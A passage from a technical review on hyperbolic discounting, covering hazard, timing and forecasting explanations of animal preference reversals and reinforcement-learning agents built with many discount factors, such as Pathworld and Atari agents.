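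Halevy also reports Azfar's point that models do lead to inconsistent choices when the discount rate, rather than the hazard, is unknown. If a reward survives, that is evidence of a low hazard but not of how much the agent should care about the future, so the agent has no reason to revise its discount rates. The same applies to a brain that averages over neurons with different discount rates. The neurons with low rates do not gain weight in the average just because a reward has survived, so the brain applies the same curve afresh at every moment and can reverse its preference.

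*A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences* (Saito, 2015) considers any survival probability that starts at 1 and falls continuously to zero. If a person updates correctly and ranks risky options by expected utility, their preference between two dated rewards never changes. Saito concludes that biologists and psychologists cannot explain inconsistent choice by combining a changing or unknown hazard with expected utility.

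Inconsistency can return if the person does not follow expected utility. Suppose they prefer 3 units for certain to an 80% chance of 4, but prefer a 20% chance of 4 to a 25% chance of 3. Expected utility rules this out because the larger reward is 80% as likely as the smaller one in both pairs. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect. Suppose the same person has a 25% chance of being able to collect 3 units at an early date and a 20% chance of being able to collect 4 units at a later one. They plan to wait for the 4 units. But if the 3 units are still available at the early date, they have an 80% chance of getting 4 by waiting, so they take the 3 units instead.

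Saito proves that, in continuous time, hyperbolic reversals and the common ratio effect imply each other under these assumptions. He cites a 2011 experiment by Epper, Fehr-Duda and Bruhin that found a strong correlation in people between distorted probability weighting and falling discount rates, but notes that other researchers have failed to find such a link. To explain the pigeons' behavior this way, researchers would have to show that pigeons have the same bias toward certainty and that they treat a delay as a risk.

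### Uncertainty about when the reward arrives

Dasgupta and Maskin obtained reversals from a different kind of uncertainty. In their model, the hazard is known and constant, but a reward may arrive before its expected date. Suppose a reward of size V is most likely to arrive at time T, and has a probability q per unit of time of arriving at any earlier moment. With a hazard rate of r, its value at the start is

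V × [∫ q exp(−rt) dt + (1 − qT) exp(−rT)]

where the integral runs from 0 to T. If the reward has not arrived by time t, the probability per unit of time that it will still come early rises to q/(1 − qt), but less time remains for it to do so.

Their blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. Suppose the raspberries are worth 4 units when ripe and should ripen in 5 hours, and the blackberries are worth 5 units when ripe and should ripen in 10. The hazard rate is 0.1 per hour and q is 0.08 per hour for both. At the start, the raspberries are worth 2.71 units and the blackberries 2.90, so the bird watches the blackberries. If 4 hours pass and neither has ripened or disappeared, the raspberries are worth 3.64 units and the blackberries 3.46, so the bird should switch to the raspberries.

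Waiting brings both expected dates closer, which raises both values. It also uses up chances of early ripening, and each lost chance lowers the value of the larger reward more. When the two options are equally valuable, the first effect is the same for both, so the second shifts preference toward the smaller, earlier reward. The result does not hold for every pattern of uncertainty. For example, if only the raspberries could ripen early, waiting without seeing them ripen could make them less attractive relative to the blackberries.

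Saito's result does not apply to this theory, because the theory includes uncertainty about arrival times as well as survival. But the blackbird's switch is correct, so the bird would not want to prevent it. To explain precommitment, Dasgupta and Maskin assume that an animal can judge a reward's size and likely date, but not the chance that a particular reward will arrive early. Natural selection gives the animal urges suited to the usual chance of early arrival. In a laboratory where food never comes early, those urges cause a mistaken switch, which the animal can gradually learn to block.

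That would explain why pigeons seldom precommit at first and why those that later do are mainly birds that used to switch. Dasgupta and Maskin describe this as the general pattern in the pigeon experiments and write that a large fraction of frequent switchers eventually precommitted. The evidence is weaker than their summary suggests, since only three of the ten birds in Ainslie's experiment learned to precommit consistently. The theory also needs an explanation for why pigeons can learn to avoid a misleading urge but not to lose it. Dasgupta and Maskin call this something of a puzzle and suggest that switching off an urge may be physiologically difficult.

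### An experiment with interruptions

Laboratory animals had often preferred immediate rewards in experiments without interruptions. Henly, Ostdiek and colleagues (2008), in *The discounting-by-interruptions hypothesis*, tested whether interruptions strengthened this preference. They let captive blue jays choose between rewards and varied how often interruptions occurred and how long they lasted, in a factorial design to separate the two effects. The results did not support the hypothesis that animals discount because of interruptions.

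Stevens and Stephens (2010) report in *The Adaptive Nature of Impulsivity* that the expected increase in choices of the smaller-sooner reward did not appear, and that a 1992 experiment by King and Logue with people did not find it either. The effect could have been large. If interruptions add a known hazard of 0.05 per second, a reward that takes 9 seconds longer than another should lose 36% of its relative value.

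The result counts against the idea that jays adjust their discounting to recent risks, but is weaker evidence against Sozou's account of where discounting came from. An animal that simply learned how often each option produced a reward should also have avoided long waits that often ended without one, whatever the cause of its ordinary discounting. The jays may have learned little about the interruptions, or relied on expectations that a few weeks of experience could not change.

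### The size of the risk

The measured discount rates are also too steep for collection risk to explain easily. If a pigeon has a k of 1 per second, Sozou's formula gives a reward a 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, chance of surviving one second. Blanchard and Hayden's monkeys had k values from 0.38 to 0.77 per second, which would mean a 28% to 44% chance of losing the reward in the first second. Stevens and Stephens think interruptions in nature are probably much rarer than this, although they say researchers have almost no rigorous measurements of them.

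Some of the gap may come from how researchers measure k. An animal that seeks a high reward rate but underweights the time after a reward can have a high k without expecting any loss. But even if collection risk accounted for only a tenth of the pigeon's k, the bird would have to expect a 9% chance of losing the reward in the first second.

Experience should also reduce the expected hazard. Suppose an animal begins with k = 1 per second and then waits 10 seconds on each of 100 trials without losing a reward. If it treats all the trials as evidence about one hazard, its k should fall to 1/(1 + 1,000), or about 0.001 per second. A reward would then lose half its value at a delay of about 17 minutes. An animal that expects a new hazard on every trial should still learn that hazards in this apparatus are usually low. Yet most of Ainslie and Herrnstein's pigeons took the small reward at the shortest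 delay after months of trials.

If losses do occur, experience should change the shape of the curve. After n losses in S seconds of waiting, Sozou's prior becomes a gamma distribution, and the discount function is

D(t) = [1 + t/(S + 1/k)]^−(n + 1)

With k = 1 per second, 50 losses in 1,000 seconds give an expected hazard of 0.051 per second and an almost exponential curve. For a choice between one pellet and three, the indifference line would have a slope of about 1.02, compared with 3 for the original hyperbola. Experienced animals should therefore discount very little if they have not lost rewards, and almost exponentially if they have. Mazur and Biondi's pigeons and rats did neither, despite their long experience of the task.

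### Expectations from outside the laboratory

Defenders of the hazard account can reply that an animal's expectations come from natural selection or from years of life outside the experiment, so a few hundred safe trials might have little effect. This would explain both the persistent discounting and the result with the jays. It could also explain precommitment, because an animal that applies a fixed curve at every moment, without updating, will reverse its preferences.

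The reply makes the theory harder to test, since a fixed belief about risk and a fixed preference for early reward can produce the same choices. There are still ways to tell them apart:

- Researchers could measure how often animals lose food while waiting for it in the wild, and predict each species' k from those rates. If risk explains why pigeons discount four or five times as steeply as rats, pigeons should face correspondingly greater losses.
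- They could raise groups of animals with different risks of loss and then test all of them in the same task without losses. If the groups differed, that would support expectations learned over a lifetime. If they did not, an evolved expectation would still be possible.

The comparison between species would be convincing only if researchers made their predictions before measuring discounting. Fawcett, McNamara and Houston (2012), in *When is it adaptive to be patient?*, criticize the habit of inventing ecological explanations after finding that one species is more patient than another.

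Fawcett and colleagues also show that collection risk has different effects in different settings. They add an opportunity cost, the food an animal could have found elsewhere during the wait. Let R be the reward, D the delay, α the rate of interruptions and γ the rate at which the animal gains food elsewhere. (This γ is not a discount factor.) In a single choice, the animal should maximize

R exp(−αD) − γD

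The table applies their formulas to a choice between 2 units after 1 second and 4 units after 10 seconds, with interruptions at 0.05 per second. In the last row, an interruption ends the whole series of choices instead of making the animal lose one reward.

| Situation | Quantity to maximize | Best choice at 1 and 10 s | Best choice with 40 s added to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice, no food elsewhere | R exp(−αD) | 4 units | 4 units |
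| One choice, 0.05 units per second elsewhere | R exp(−αD) − γD | 4 units | 2 units |
| Endless repeated choices | R exp(−αD)/D | 2 units | 4 units |
| Repeated choices until an interruption | R/(exp(αD) − 1) | 2 units | 4 units |

Preferences can therefore reverse in either direction even when the hazard is known and constant. In the last two rows, the reversal comes from repeating the choice, as in other theories of rate maximization, and does not require uncertainty about the hazard. No version of the model reproduces every pattern in the animal data. The version with a single choice and food available elsewhere predicts that animals discount large rewards less steeply, but it predicts a reversal in the opposite direction from the usual one. The repeated-choice version predicts the usual direction but no effect of reward size. The lack of a size effect fits the pigeons and rats that Green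 and colleagues tested better than it fits people.

Fawcett and colleagues doubt that animals often face a choice like the standard task in nature. Fruit takes days to ripen, which weakens the blackbird example as an explanation for choices about delays of a few seconds. The risk of losing the fruit also probably rises as it becomes more attractive to competitors. An animal opening a nut or a shellfish has to wait for its food but is unlikely to lose it in the meantime. If animals have no evolved strategy for the laboratory task, their choices there may come from a rule suited to some other problem, and a k measured in that task would be a poor guide to the risks their ancestors faced.

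### Separating uncertain hazards from mixed neural rates

Beliefs about risk and a fixed mixture of neural discount rates can produce the same hyperbola in a single test, but the curve should change differently with evidence. Adding interruptions would be a weak test by itself, because an animal with mixed neural rates could also learn that long waits often go unrewarded. Removing interruptions is more informative, because long experience without losses should make an animal that discounts out of uncertainty about the risk much more patient, but should not make an animal with mixed neural rates discount less than usual.

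A surprise offer during a wait would test more directly whether an animal updates its belief about the hazard. Suppose an animal with k = 0.2 per second has waited 20 seconds for 4 units of food, with 10 seconds left, and the experimenter offers it 2 units immediately. If it has updated its belief, the 4 units are worth 2.86 to it and it should refuse the offer. If it instead averages over fixed neural rates, they are worth 1.33 and it should accept. The offers would have to be rare so that the animal did not learn to wait for them.

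Recordings of single neurons could mislead if each neuron represented one possible hazard rate. Those neurons would discount exponentially at different rates, much like the ones Masset and colleagues found, but the brain would give more weight to the neurons that discount more slowly as a wait continued without a loss. Researchers would therefore need to record neurons and test for this change in weights in the same animals.

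| Test | Uncertain hazard with updating | Fixed mixture of neural rates |
|---|---|---|
| Change the interruption statistics | Many safe waits make discounting nearly disappear; many losses make it nearly exponential | Safe waits leave the usual discounting in place; losses add an exponential decline to it |
| Let the reward survive a wait of s seconds | k for the remaining wait falls to k/(1 + ks), and the original plan does not change | k for the remaining wait stays the same, and preference can reverse |
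| Record single neurons | Neurons share one hyperbolic curve that flattens during a safe wait, or have different exponential rates whose weights shift toward the patient ones | Neurons have different exponential rates, and their weights do not depend on whether the reward has survived |

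## Can noisy timing and forecasting produce a hyperbola?

An animal that faces no risk and whose neurons all discount at the same rate could still appear to discount hyperbolically if it judges time or future rewards imperfectly. One explanation is that long delays feel shorter than they are. Another is that the animal values later rewards as much as immediate ones but forecasts them less accurately.

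### Logarithmic time

Suppose an animal discounts exponentially, but by its own sense of time, s, which grows more slowly than clock time t:

s(t) = ln(1 + at)/a

For very short delays, s is close to t. The constant a sets how strongly the scale compresses longer ones. With a = 0.2 per second, 5 seconds count as 3.5 and 30 seconds count as 9.7. If value falls at a rate r per subjective second, the discount function is

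D(t) = exp(−r × ln(1 + at)/a) = (1 + at)^(−r/a)

because exp(ln(1 + at)) is 1 + at. When r equals a, this is the simple hyperbola. Namboodiri and colleagues trace this argument through several earlier papers.

Compressed time also explains preference reversals. With a and r both 0.2, the animal will wait for 4 units instead of taking 2 only if the extra wait feels shorter than ln 2/0.2, or about 3.5, subjective seconds. If the 2 units come in 1 second and the 4 in 10, the extra wait feels like 4.6 seconds, so the animal takes the 2. If they come in 21 and 30 seconds, the extra wait feels like 1.5 seconds, so it prefers the 4. Because the animal measures delays from the present, its preference switches to the 2 units as they get closer, which gives it a reason to commit to the 4 in advance.

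However, this account doesn't require r to equal a, and the slope test depends on their ratio. The indifference line has a slope of (A₂/A₁)^(a/r). Suppose r equals a in rats, and pigeons have the same a but an r five times as high. For a choice between one pellet and three, the slope would be 3 in rats but about 1.25 in pigeons. To match Mazur and Biondi's results in both species, a would also have to be about five times as high in pigeons.

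### Scalar timing

When animals time an interval, their typical error grows in proportion to its length, which is called the scalar property. An animal whose estimates of 5 seconds are typically off by 1 second will be off by about 6 seconds when it times 30. This is one reason to suspect that animals represent time on a logarithmic scale, because constant noise on that scale would produce the same pattern. However, a linear clock would also produce it if its noise grew in proportion to the interval.

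Tests of how animals divide an interval also leave open whether they perceive time linearly or logarithmically. Marshall, Smith and Kirkpatrick (2014), in *Mechanisms of impulsive choice*, trained 12 rats to press one lever after a 4-second light and another after a 12-second light, then tried durations in between. The rats switched levers at a duration significantly below the arithmetic mean of 8 seconds and not significantly different from the geometric mean of 6.9, which is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. But an animal with a linear clock would also switch there if it compared durations by their ratio. Andrews, Dunn and colleagues (2021), in *Time perception and patience*, found similar switch points in starlings and suggest that the birds may be allowing for their greater uncertainty about long intervals.

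Scalar errors could bend the discount curve even with a linear clock. Suppose an animal learns a reward's value by averaging over many perceived delays. Overestimating a delay by 20% has the same effect as discounting at a rate 20% too high, so scalar noise acts like a mixture of discount rates. If perceived delays follow a gamma distribution, and v is their standard deviation divided by their mean, the average discount function is

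D(t) = (1 + v²rt)^(−1/v²)

An exact hyperbola requires v = 1, which means that the typical error is as long as the interval itself.

| Timing error as a fraction of the interval (v) | Slope for one pellet against three |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 |
| 0.3 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.32 |
| 1.0 | 3.00 |

Namboodiri and colleagues put typical values of v in animals between 0.1 and 0.5, so timing errors alone are too small to turn an exponential into the observed hyperbola. The starlings' pecks were more spread out than this range implies, but the birds lost nothing by pecking early, so their timing errors were probably smaller than the spread suggests.

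Animals also time delays accurately on average. Andrews and colleagues trained starlings to expect food after 5, 15 or 45 seconds, and on trials without food the birds pecked fastest at about 4.8, 14.2 and 41.4 seconds. Namboodiri and colleagues use this kind of accuracy to argue that misperceived time cannot fully explain why monkeys underweight post-reward delays. Such accuracy is weaker evidence against a logarithmic scale, because an animal that stores and reproduces an interval on the same compressed scale will still respond at the right time. But the compression would have to be severe. If a equaled 0.54 per second, a typical k for starlings, 45 seconds would count as only 2.5 times as long as 5 seconds. Defenders of the logarithmic account would then need to explain why a bird that can act on the true interval uses such a distorted one to value food.

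### Noisy forecasts of value

In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2017) consider an agent that is perfectly patient but cannot tell exactly how good a future reward will be. The reward's true value is u. Before imagining the reward, the agent knows only that the values of such rewards average zero, with variance P. It then imagines the reward and gets a noisy forecast, x = u + e. The error e averages zero, and its variance, nt, grows in proportion to the delay t.

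The agent should not take the forecast at face value, because an extreme forecast probably owes some of its size to error. If it multiplies x by a weight w, its expected squared error is

E[(wx − u)²] = (1 − w)²P + w²nt

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = P/(P + nt) = 1/(1 + ct), with c = n/P

The forecast errors average out, so the agent's mean estimate of a reward worth u after a delay t is u/(1 + ct). Its choices look hyperbolic on average, although it would enjoy the reward just as much later.

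The constant c is the noise variance added by each second of delay, divided by P, the variance of the rewards. If P is 4 and each second adds 0.8, c is 0.2 per second. The reward loses half its apparent value at 5 seconds, when the accumulated noise variance equals P. Reducing the added variance to 0.2 per second would move that point to 20 seconds. Raising P to 16 would have the same effect, because an agent used to widely varying rewards has less reason to distrust an extreme forecast.

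The hyperbola depends on the noise variance growing linearly with delay, as it would if each second added an independent error. Exponential discounting would require the variance to grow exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson consider implausible. Forecast noise that followed the scalar property would not give the usual hyperbola either. Its standard deviation would grow in proportion to the delay and its variance with the square of the delay, so the discount function would be 1/(1 + bt²). With b = 0.04, a reward would keep 96% of its value at 1 second and 50% at 5 seconds, and its local discount rate would rise until 5 seconds and then fall.

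If the prior mean is μ instead of zero, the average estimate is μ + (u − μ)/(1 + ct), so distant rewards all seem close to μ. Suppose a pigeon expects an average of 3 units because its apparatus has always delivered either 2 or 4. With c = 0.2, it would on average value 2 units after 1 second at 2.17 and 4 units after 10 seconds at 3.33. It would value the larger reward more on average, whatever the two delays. Gabaix and Laibson argue that the mean is often near zero because good and bad events are both common, and even pleasant events can be a net loss if they displace something better. Those reasons are less convincing for an apparatus that delivers only grain.

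Experienced pigeons also choose too consistently to fit this model. With P = 4 and n = 0.8, the agent with a prior mean of zero would take 2 units after 1 second over 4 units after 10 seconds on about 61% of trials. Adding 20 seconds to both delays would lower that to about 43%. Ainslie and Herrnstein's pigeons switched much more sharply. A bird could become more consistent by averaging its forecasts over many trials, but that would also reduce the noise and make the bird more patient. Most of those birds did not become more patient over months of trials.

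Noisy forecasting also makes it hard to explain why some pigeons precommitted to prevent a preference reversal. The agent's preference can reverse as its forecasts improve, but it has no reason to prevent this because its later choice will rest on better information.

The theory does better at explaining why patience varies between tasks. Gabaix and Laibson cite Blanchard and Hayden's foraging results and a 2014 experiment by Addessi and colleagues, in which capuchin monkeys became less patient when one symbol stood for several future rewards instead of one. Forecasting noise may therefore add to discounting in unfamiliar tasks, even if it cannot explain the choices of highly trained pigeons.

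### Timing precision and patience

If timing affects choice, animals that time well should choose differently from those that time badly. Marshall and colleagues also let their 12 rats choose between one pellet after 2.5 to 30 seconds and two pellets after 30 seconds. Rats with more variable timing in the light task chose the two pellets less often (correlation −0.73), but with so few rats the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.92 to −0.27. The duration at which a rat switched levers did not correlate significantly with its choices. The lack of a significant correlation is weak evidence against logarithmic time, because raising a from 0.1 to 0.5 per second would move the switch point by only about 0.4 seconds.

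In *Isolating the delay component of impulsive choice in adolescent rats*, McClure, Podos and Richardson (2014) also found that rats with more precise timing chose less impulsively. Their task kept the reward size constant, so differences in how rats valued larger rewards could not explain the result.

Training studies test whether the link is causal. Smith, Marshall and Kirkpatrick (*Mechanisms of impulsive choice*, 2015) trained rats on one of three schedules. One rewarded lever presses only if the rat had waited long enough since the last press, and the others made food available after fixed or variable intervals. After all three, the rats chose the larger-later reward more often and timed the delays more precisely. Bailey, Peterson and colleagues (*Durability and generalizability of time-based intervention effects on impulsive choice in rats*, 2018) followed rats for nine months. They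 found that the effect of fixed-interval training lasted, while variable-interval training helped only in some tests.

These results show that experience with delays can make rats more patient, but they don't show that better timing is the reason. The training also gives rats practice in waiting, which could itself make them more patient. Rats improved in both timing and patience even when trained on variable intervals, which offer no single duration to learn. Marshall and colleagues also suggest that a dislike of waiting may come first, since a rat that avoids long delays gets less practice at timing them.

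The direction of the correlation is a problem for the idea that imprecise timing causes discounting. Namboodiri and colleagues point out that an animal that cannot tell two delays apart should take the larger reward, so poor timers should be more patient. In their theory, the window of past time that sets an animal's patience also sets its sense of time. A delay t registers as t/(1 + t/T), where T is the length of the window. With a 10-second window, 10 seconds register as 5 and 40 seconds as 8. A longer window makes the scale more nearly linear, timing more precise and discounting shallower. When they proposed this in 2014, nobody had tested whether changing the window changes all three.

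Andrews and colleagues showed that timing errors can make an animal more impulsive or more patient, depending on the kind of error. In their model, an animal discounts hyperbolically and averages the value of a reward over its noisy estimates of the delay. Because the discount curve is convex, underestimating a delay raises the value more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it, so noise raises the average. Noise of a fixed size raises the value of the sooner reward more, because the curve is steepest there, which makes the animal more impulsive. Noise that grows with the delay mainly raises the value of the later reward and makes the animal more patient.

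They tested this in 27 starlings that had chosen between one pellet after 3 seconds and two after 8. For each standard deviation increase in the growing component of the noise, the share of impulsive choices was 10 percentage points lower. For the fixed component, it was 6 points higher, but that result was not statistically significant. Andrews and colleagues suggest that the rat studies may have measured mainly fixed noise, though none of those studies separated the two components. The starling data cannot fully separate them either, because birds with more of one tended to have less of the other (correlation −0.79). The model also assumes a hyperbola, so it can explain why some animals discount more steeply than others but not where the hyperbola comes from.

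### Precision that depends on motivation

In *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine*, an animal's precision depends on how much it stands to gain. Let λ₀ be the precision of its prior knowledge, where precision is 1 divided by variance, and λ the precision of new information. Combining the two leaves an average squared error of 1/(λ + λ₀). The animal weighs this error by the reward at stake, R, and pays a cost κ per unit of information, so it minimizes

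R/(λ + λ₀) + (κ/2) ln(1 + λ/λ₀)

The solution is λ = 2R/κ − λ₀, or zero if that is negative. If κ and λ₀ are both 1, the animal ignores new information when R is 0.5 or less. It gives new information half of the total weight in its estimate when R is 1, and three quarters when R is 2.

In the model, tonic dopamine, the slowly changing background level, signals average reward and so sets this precision. The model accounts for timing errors in people with untreated Parkinson's disease, who have low dopamine. They reproduce short intervals as too long and long ones as too short, as if drawn toward an average, and medication corrects this. The model also fits experiments by Bizo and White in which pigeons' internal clocks seemed to speed up when food depended on good timing and slow down when free food was plentiful.

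The model does not produce a hyperbola by itself, because it explains what sets precision but not how noise grows with delay. It also leaves open whether higher stakes make an animal more or less patient. If higher stakes make forecasts more precise, they should lower c and make the animal more patient. But in the model, greater precision comes with a faster clock, which makes the wait seem longer and the animal less patient. These effects might cancel out, which could explain why Green and colleagues found no consistent effect of reward size in pigeons and rats, but the same result would appear if neither effect existed.

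### Separating timing from forecasting

An experiment could separate the accounts by giving an animal better information about a delayed reward without changing the delay or the animal's timing ability. For example, the size of the later reward could vary from trial to trial, with the food shown in advance on only some trials. The noisy-forecast theory predicts that choices will depend more on the reward's true size when the animal can see it. When the later reward is better than the animal expects, seeing it would, on average, make the animal appear more patient. The logarithmic-time account predicts no such change. Gabaix and Laibson cite a similar result from Peters and Büchel, who found that vivid images of a future period raised the value people placed on rewards due then. Seeing food could also tempt an animal to choose impulsively, so the experiment would need trials in which both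 rewards were visible.

Another test is to vary the range of rewards an animal has learned to expect. A wider range makes P larger and c smaller, so the animal should discount less even when the average reward and the delays are the same. The logarithmic-time account again predicts no change.

Stimulating dopamine neurons would test the link between precision and clock speed. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* predicts that, when all trials are equally long, stimulation after the reward will make animals more patient, because the smaller-sooner option has the longer post-reward delay. By the same reasoning, speeding up the clock with stimulation before the reward should make them less patient. If both kinds of stimulation changed patience in the same direction, clock speed could not fully explain the effect.

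## What happens when artificial agents are given several discount rates?

Programmers choose how an artificial agent discounts, so they can give it several discount rates and see what changes. Hyperbolic discounting is hard to implement with the standard temporal-difference (TD) learning rule because each update applies the same multiplier, γ, however long the remaining wait is.

Researchers have found two main ways around this. One makes the multiplier depend on the value itself. The other runs the ordinary update with many discount factors in parallel and combines the results.

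### A discount that depends on value

William Alexander and Joshua Brown took the first approach in 2010. Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014), in *Discounting of reward sequences*, give the rule as

V = (R + V′)/(1 + kV′/r̄)

where R is the reward on the current step, V′ is the next state's value, and r̄ is the total reward the agent expects on the trial. During a wait R is zero, and taking reciprocals gives

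1/V = 1/V′ + k/r̄

Each step of delay adds the same amount to 1/V. If the trial brings one reward of size r̄, its value n steps before it arrives is r̄/(1 + kn), an exact hyperbola. The rule works because V′/r̄ measures how much the reward has already been discounted, and so how long the remaining wait is.

The agent must therefore know the reward's size separately from its value. If r̄ were always 1, an agent with k = 0.2 would discount a reward of 4 units as if k were 0.8. Preference reversals also depend on r̄. If two options shared the same r̄, each extra second would add the same amount to the reciprocals of both values, and the agent's preference would never change. For its preference to reverse, the agent must use r̄ = 2 for a 2-unit reward and r̄ = 4 for a 4-unit one, but before it chooses, either reward could follow. Kurth-Nelson and Redish later argued that the model could not precommit.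 Zarr and colleagues replied that it did precommit in unpublished simulations, once r̄ stood for the reward remaining on the trial.

The two approaches also value a series of rewards differently. Suppose 2 units arrive after 5 steps and another 2 after 10, with k = 0.2 per step. Discounted separately, they are worth 1.67 units in total. Alexander and Brown's rule, with r̄ = 4, gives 1.78 because each reward raises the value of the other. Zarr, Alexander and Brown compared the approaches by asking 25 people to choose between an immediate payment and three later payments of $1,000, all hypothetical. Separate hyperbolic discounting generally fitted the choices better, which counts against Alexander and Brown's rule. However, choices about hypothetical payments spread over years are weak evidence of how animals value food a few seconds away.

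van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, describe an alternative that keeps a single exponential discount factor and changes how the agent counts reward. For a reference reward r, the agent counts a reward R as

r × exp[η(R/r − 1)], with η = −ln γ/k

The agent then prefers R after t seconds to r immediately when R/r is greater than 1 + kt, exactly as a hyperbolic agent would. With k = 0.2 per second, it will wait up to 5 seconds for 4 units rather than take 2 immediately. But the match holds only when the smaller reward is immediate. If the smaller reward is 20 seconds away, this agent will still wait only 5 more seconds for the larger one, while a hyperbolic agent will wait 25 more. Its indifference line therefore has a slope of 1, which the pigeon and rat data rule out.

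### Many exponential learners

Fedus and colleagues took the second approach, which Kurth-Nelson and Redish had earlier used in a model of animal choice. It starts from a more general form of the identity behind that model,

∫ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1 + kt)

with γ running from 0 to 1.

The same identity applies to whole streams of reward. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then following a given policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions. With hyperbolic discounting,

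Q(s, a) = E[Σ R_t/(1 + kt)] = ∫ E[Σ (γ^k)^t R_t] dγ

The expression inside the integral is an ordinary Q-value with a discount factor of γ^k, so TD learning can estimate it. An agent that learned one such Q-value for every γ could average them to get the hyperbolic value.

This requires the total discounted reward to be finite, but with a simple hyperbola it can be infinite in a task that never ends. With k = 0.2 per second, a steady reward of 1 unit per second is worth about 15 units over 100 seconds and 38 over 10,000, and the total grows without limit. Fedus and colleagues therefore consider only tasks that end. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* proves that, for bounded rewards, raising the hyperbola's denominator to any power above 1 keeps the total finite.

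A real agent can learn only a limited number of values, so Fedus and colleagues replace the integral with a sum. They divide the range of γ into intervals, multiply the width of each by the value learned at its lower end, and add the results. With k = 1 and four equal intervals, the sum weights a reward one step away by 0.375 and a reward ten steps away by 0.014, compared with 0.5 and 0.091 under the hyperbola. The weights at long delays depend on discount factors close to 1, so the researchers place more of their learners there. But learning can become unstable as a discount factor approaches 1, so they also set a maximum.

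### Hidden hazards in Pathworld

Fedus and colleagues tested the method in Pathworld, a small environment in which the agent makes one choice. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i units. During training, the agent could not die. In the test, it could die before reaching the reward, at a hidden hazard rate drawn for each episode from Sozou's exponential prior with a mean of 0.05 per step. On average, path i is then worth i/(1 + 0.05i²).

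The hyperbolic agent estimated these values with a mean squared error of 0.002, while agents with a single discount factor had errors from 0.566 to 2.809. An agent with γ = 0.975 per step still chose the best path, but it would choose wrongly if the only options were path 1 and path 10. It would estimate path 1 at 0.98 units and path 10 at 0.80, when their true values are 0.95 and 1.67.

The hyperbolic agent's advantage depended on knowing the distribution of hazards. Its error rose to 0.493 when its k was twice the true value, and to 0.814 when its k was half the true value, which was worse than the best exponential agent. When the hazards came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235 and the best exponential agent's was 0.266. The Pathworld results therefore support hyperbolic discounting when training leaves out a risk whose distribution the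 designer roughly knows. If training had included the hazard, an agent with no discounting could have learned the correct values from experience.

### Atari and the auxiliary task

Fedus and colleagues next added ten discount factors to Rainbow, a strong Atari-playing agent at the time. One neural network processed the screen and fed ten output heads, which each learned Q-values for a different discount factor. An agent that acted on the hyperbolic combination of these Q-values beat Rainbow in 14 of 19 games.

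A second agent learned the same ten sets of values but acted only on the set with the largest discount factor. It did nearly as well as the first, and the difference was not significant. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning the extra values, not from using hyperbolic discounting to choose actions. Researchers call learning such extra predictions an auxiliary task. It can help even if the agent never uses the predictions to choose actions, because it shapes the features that all the heads share.

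The second agent beat Rainbow in 39 of 60 games, tied in 3 and lost in 18. Its average score rose from about 11,800 to 65,000 in Seaquest but fell from about 21,600 to 900 in Private Eye. Newer agents have surpassed these scores, but the comparison between the two ways of acting still matters.

It was a weak test of hyperbolic discounting, however. The settings listed for the multi-horizon agents include k = 0.01 per step and a maximum discount factor of 0.99. Stopping the integral at that maximum gives a curve proportional to

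0.99^t/(1 + 0.01t)

After 100 steps, or about 7 seconds of play, a reward would keep 18% of its immediate value, compared with 50% under the full hyperbola and 37% under a single discount factor of 0.99. If the hyperbolic agent used these settings, it was less patient than the ordinary agent at every delay, and its local discount rate never fell below 0.01 per step. In Pathworld, lowering the maximum discount factor from 0.999 to 0.99 raised the error from 0.002 to 0.233.

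### Keeping to a plan

Pathworld requires only one decision. In a longer task, an agent that reapplies the same hyperbolic discount function at every moment may abandon its earlier plan. Its behavior depends on whether it can foresee or prevent this change of plan.

Suppose an agent with k = 0.2 per second will choose, 20 seconds from now, between 2 units one second after the choice and 4 units ten seconds after it. It can give up that choice now for a guaranteed 3 units 30 seconds from now. The table shows what three agents with this discount function would do.

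| Agent | Decision now | Reward it gets | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its coming reversal | Keeps the choice, expecting to take 4 units | 2 units at 21 s | 0.38 |
| Foresees its reversal | Takes the guaranteed reward | 3 units at 30 s | 0.43 |
| Can bind itself to its first plan | Keeps the choice and plans to take 4 units | 4 units at 30 s | 0.57 |

Economists call the first agent naive and the second sophisticated. A sophisticated agent works backward, predicting its last choice first and then choosing the best earlier action given that prediction. An agent's k is therefore not enough to predict its behavior over several decisions.

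An agent that simply adds up the values from many heads is usually naive. Ordinary Q-learning creates a further problem because it computes each head's values as if the agent will later take the action that head values most. In the example, the patient heads' values are based on taking the 4 units, and the impatient heads' values on taking the 2. With exponentially distributed discount rates, the combined value of keeping the choice is 0.585, more than the 0.571 that the best single plan can achieve. The identity behind the method holds when all the heads evaluate the same policy, but here they evaluate different ones.

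An agent can avoid reversals by keeping track of the time since it made its plan. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, use the update

Q_t(s, a) = R + [D(t + 1)/D(t)] × max Q_{t+1}(s′, a′)

where t is the time since the start of the episode and the maximum is over the next actions a′. With k = 0.2 per second and one-second steps, the multiplier rises from 0.833 at the start to 0.962 after 20 seconds. The agent then values both rewards as an animal would after correctly updating its belief about an unknown hazard, so it keeps to its plan.

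*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* derives the continuous-time version of this update and solves it with a neural network. It also shows how to infer a discount function from behavior. When a decision maker switches from one action to another, the two actions should have equal value, so each switch provides information much like an indifference point does.

Both papers criticize Fedus and colleagues for using a policy that does not depend on time, which they say cannot represent preference reversals. That is true only if the state leaves out how far away the rewards are. If the state includes the remaining delays, a fixed policy can choose 4 units in 30 seconds over 2 units in 21 seconds, but 2 units in 1 second over 4 units in 10 seconds. The time-dependent agent also prefers the 2 units if it starts at the shorter delays, but it will not switch during a wait. This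 makes it better suited to carrying out a plan, but a worse model of a pigeon that precommits because it would otherwise switch.

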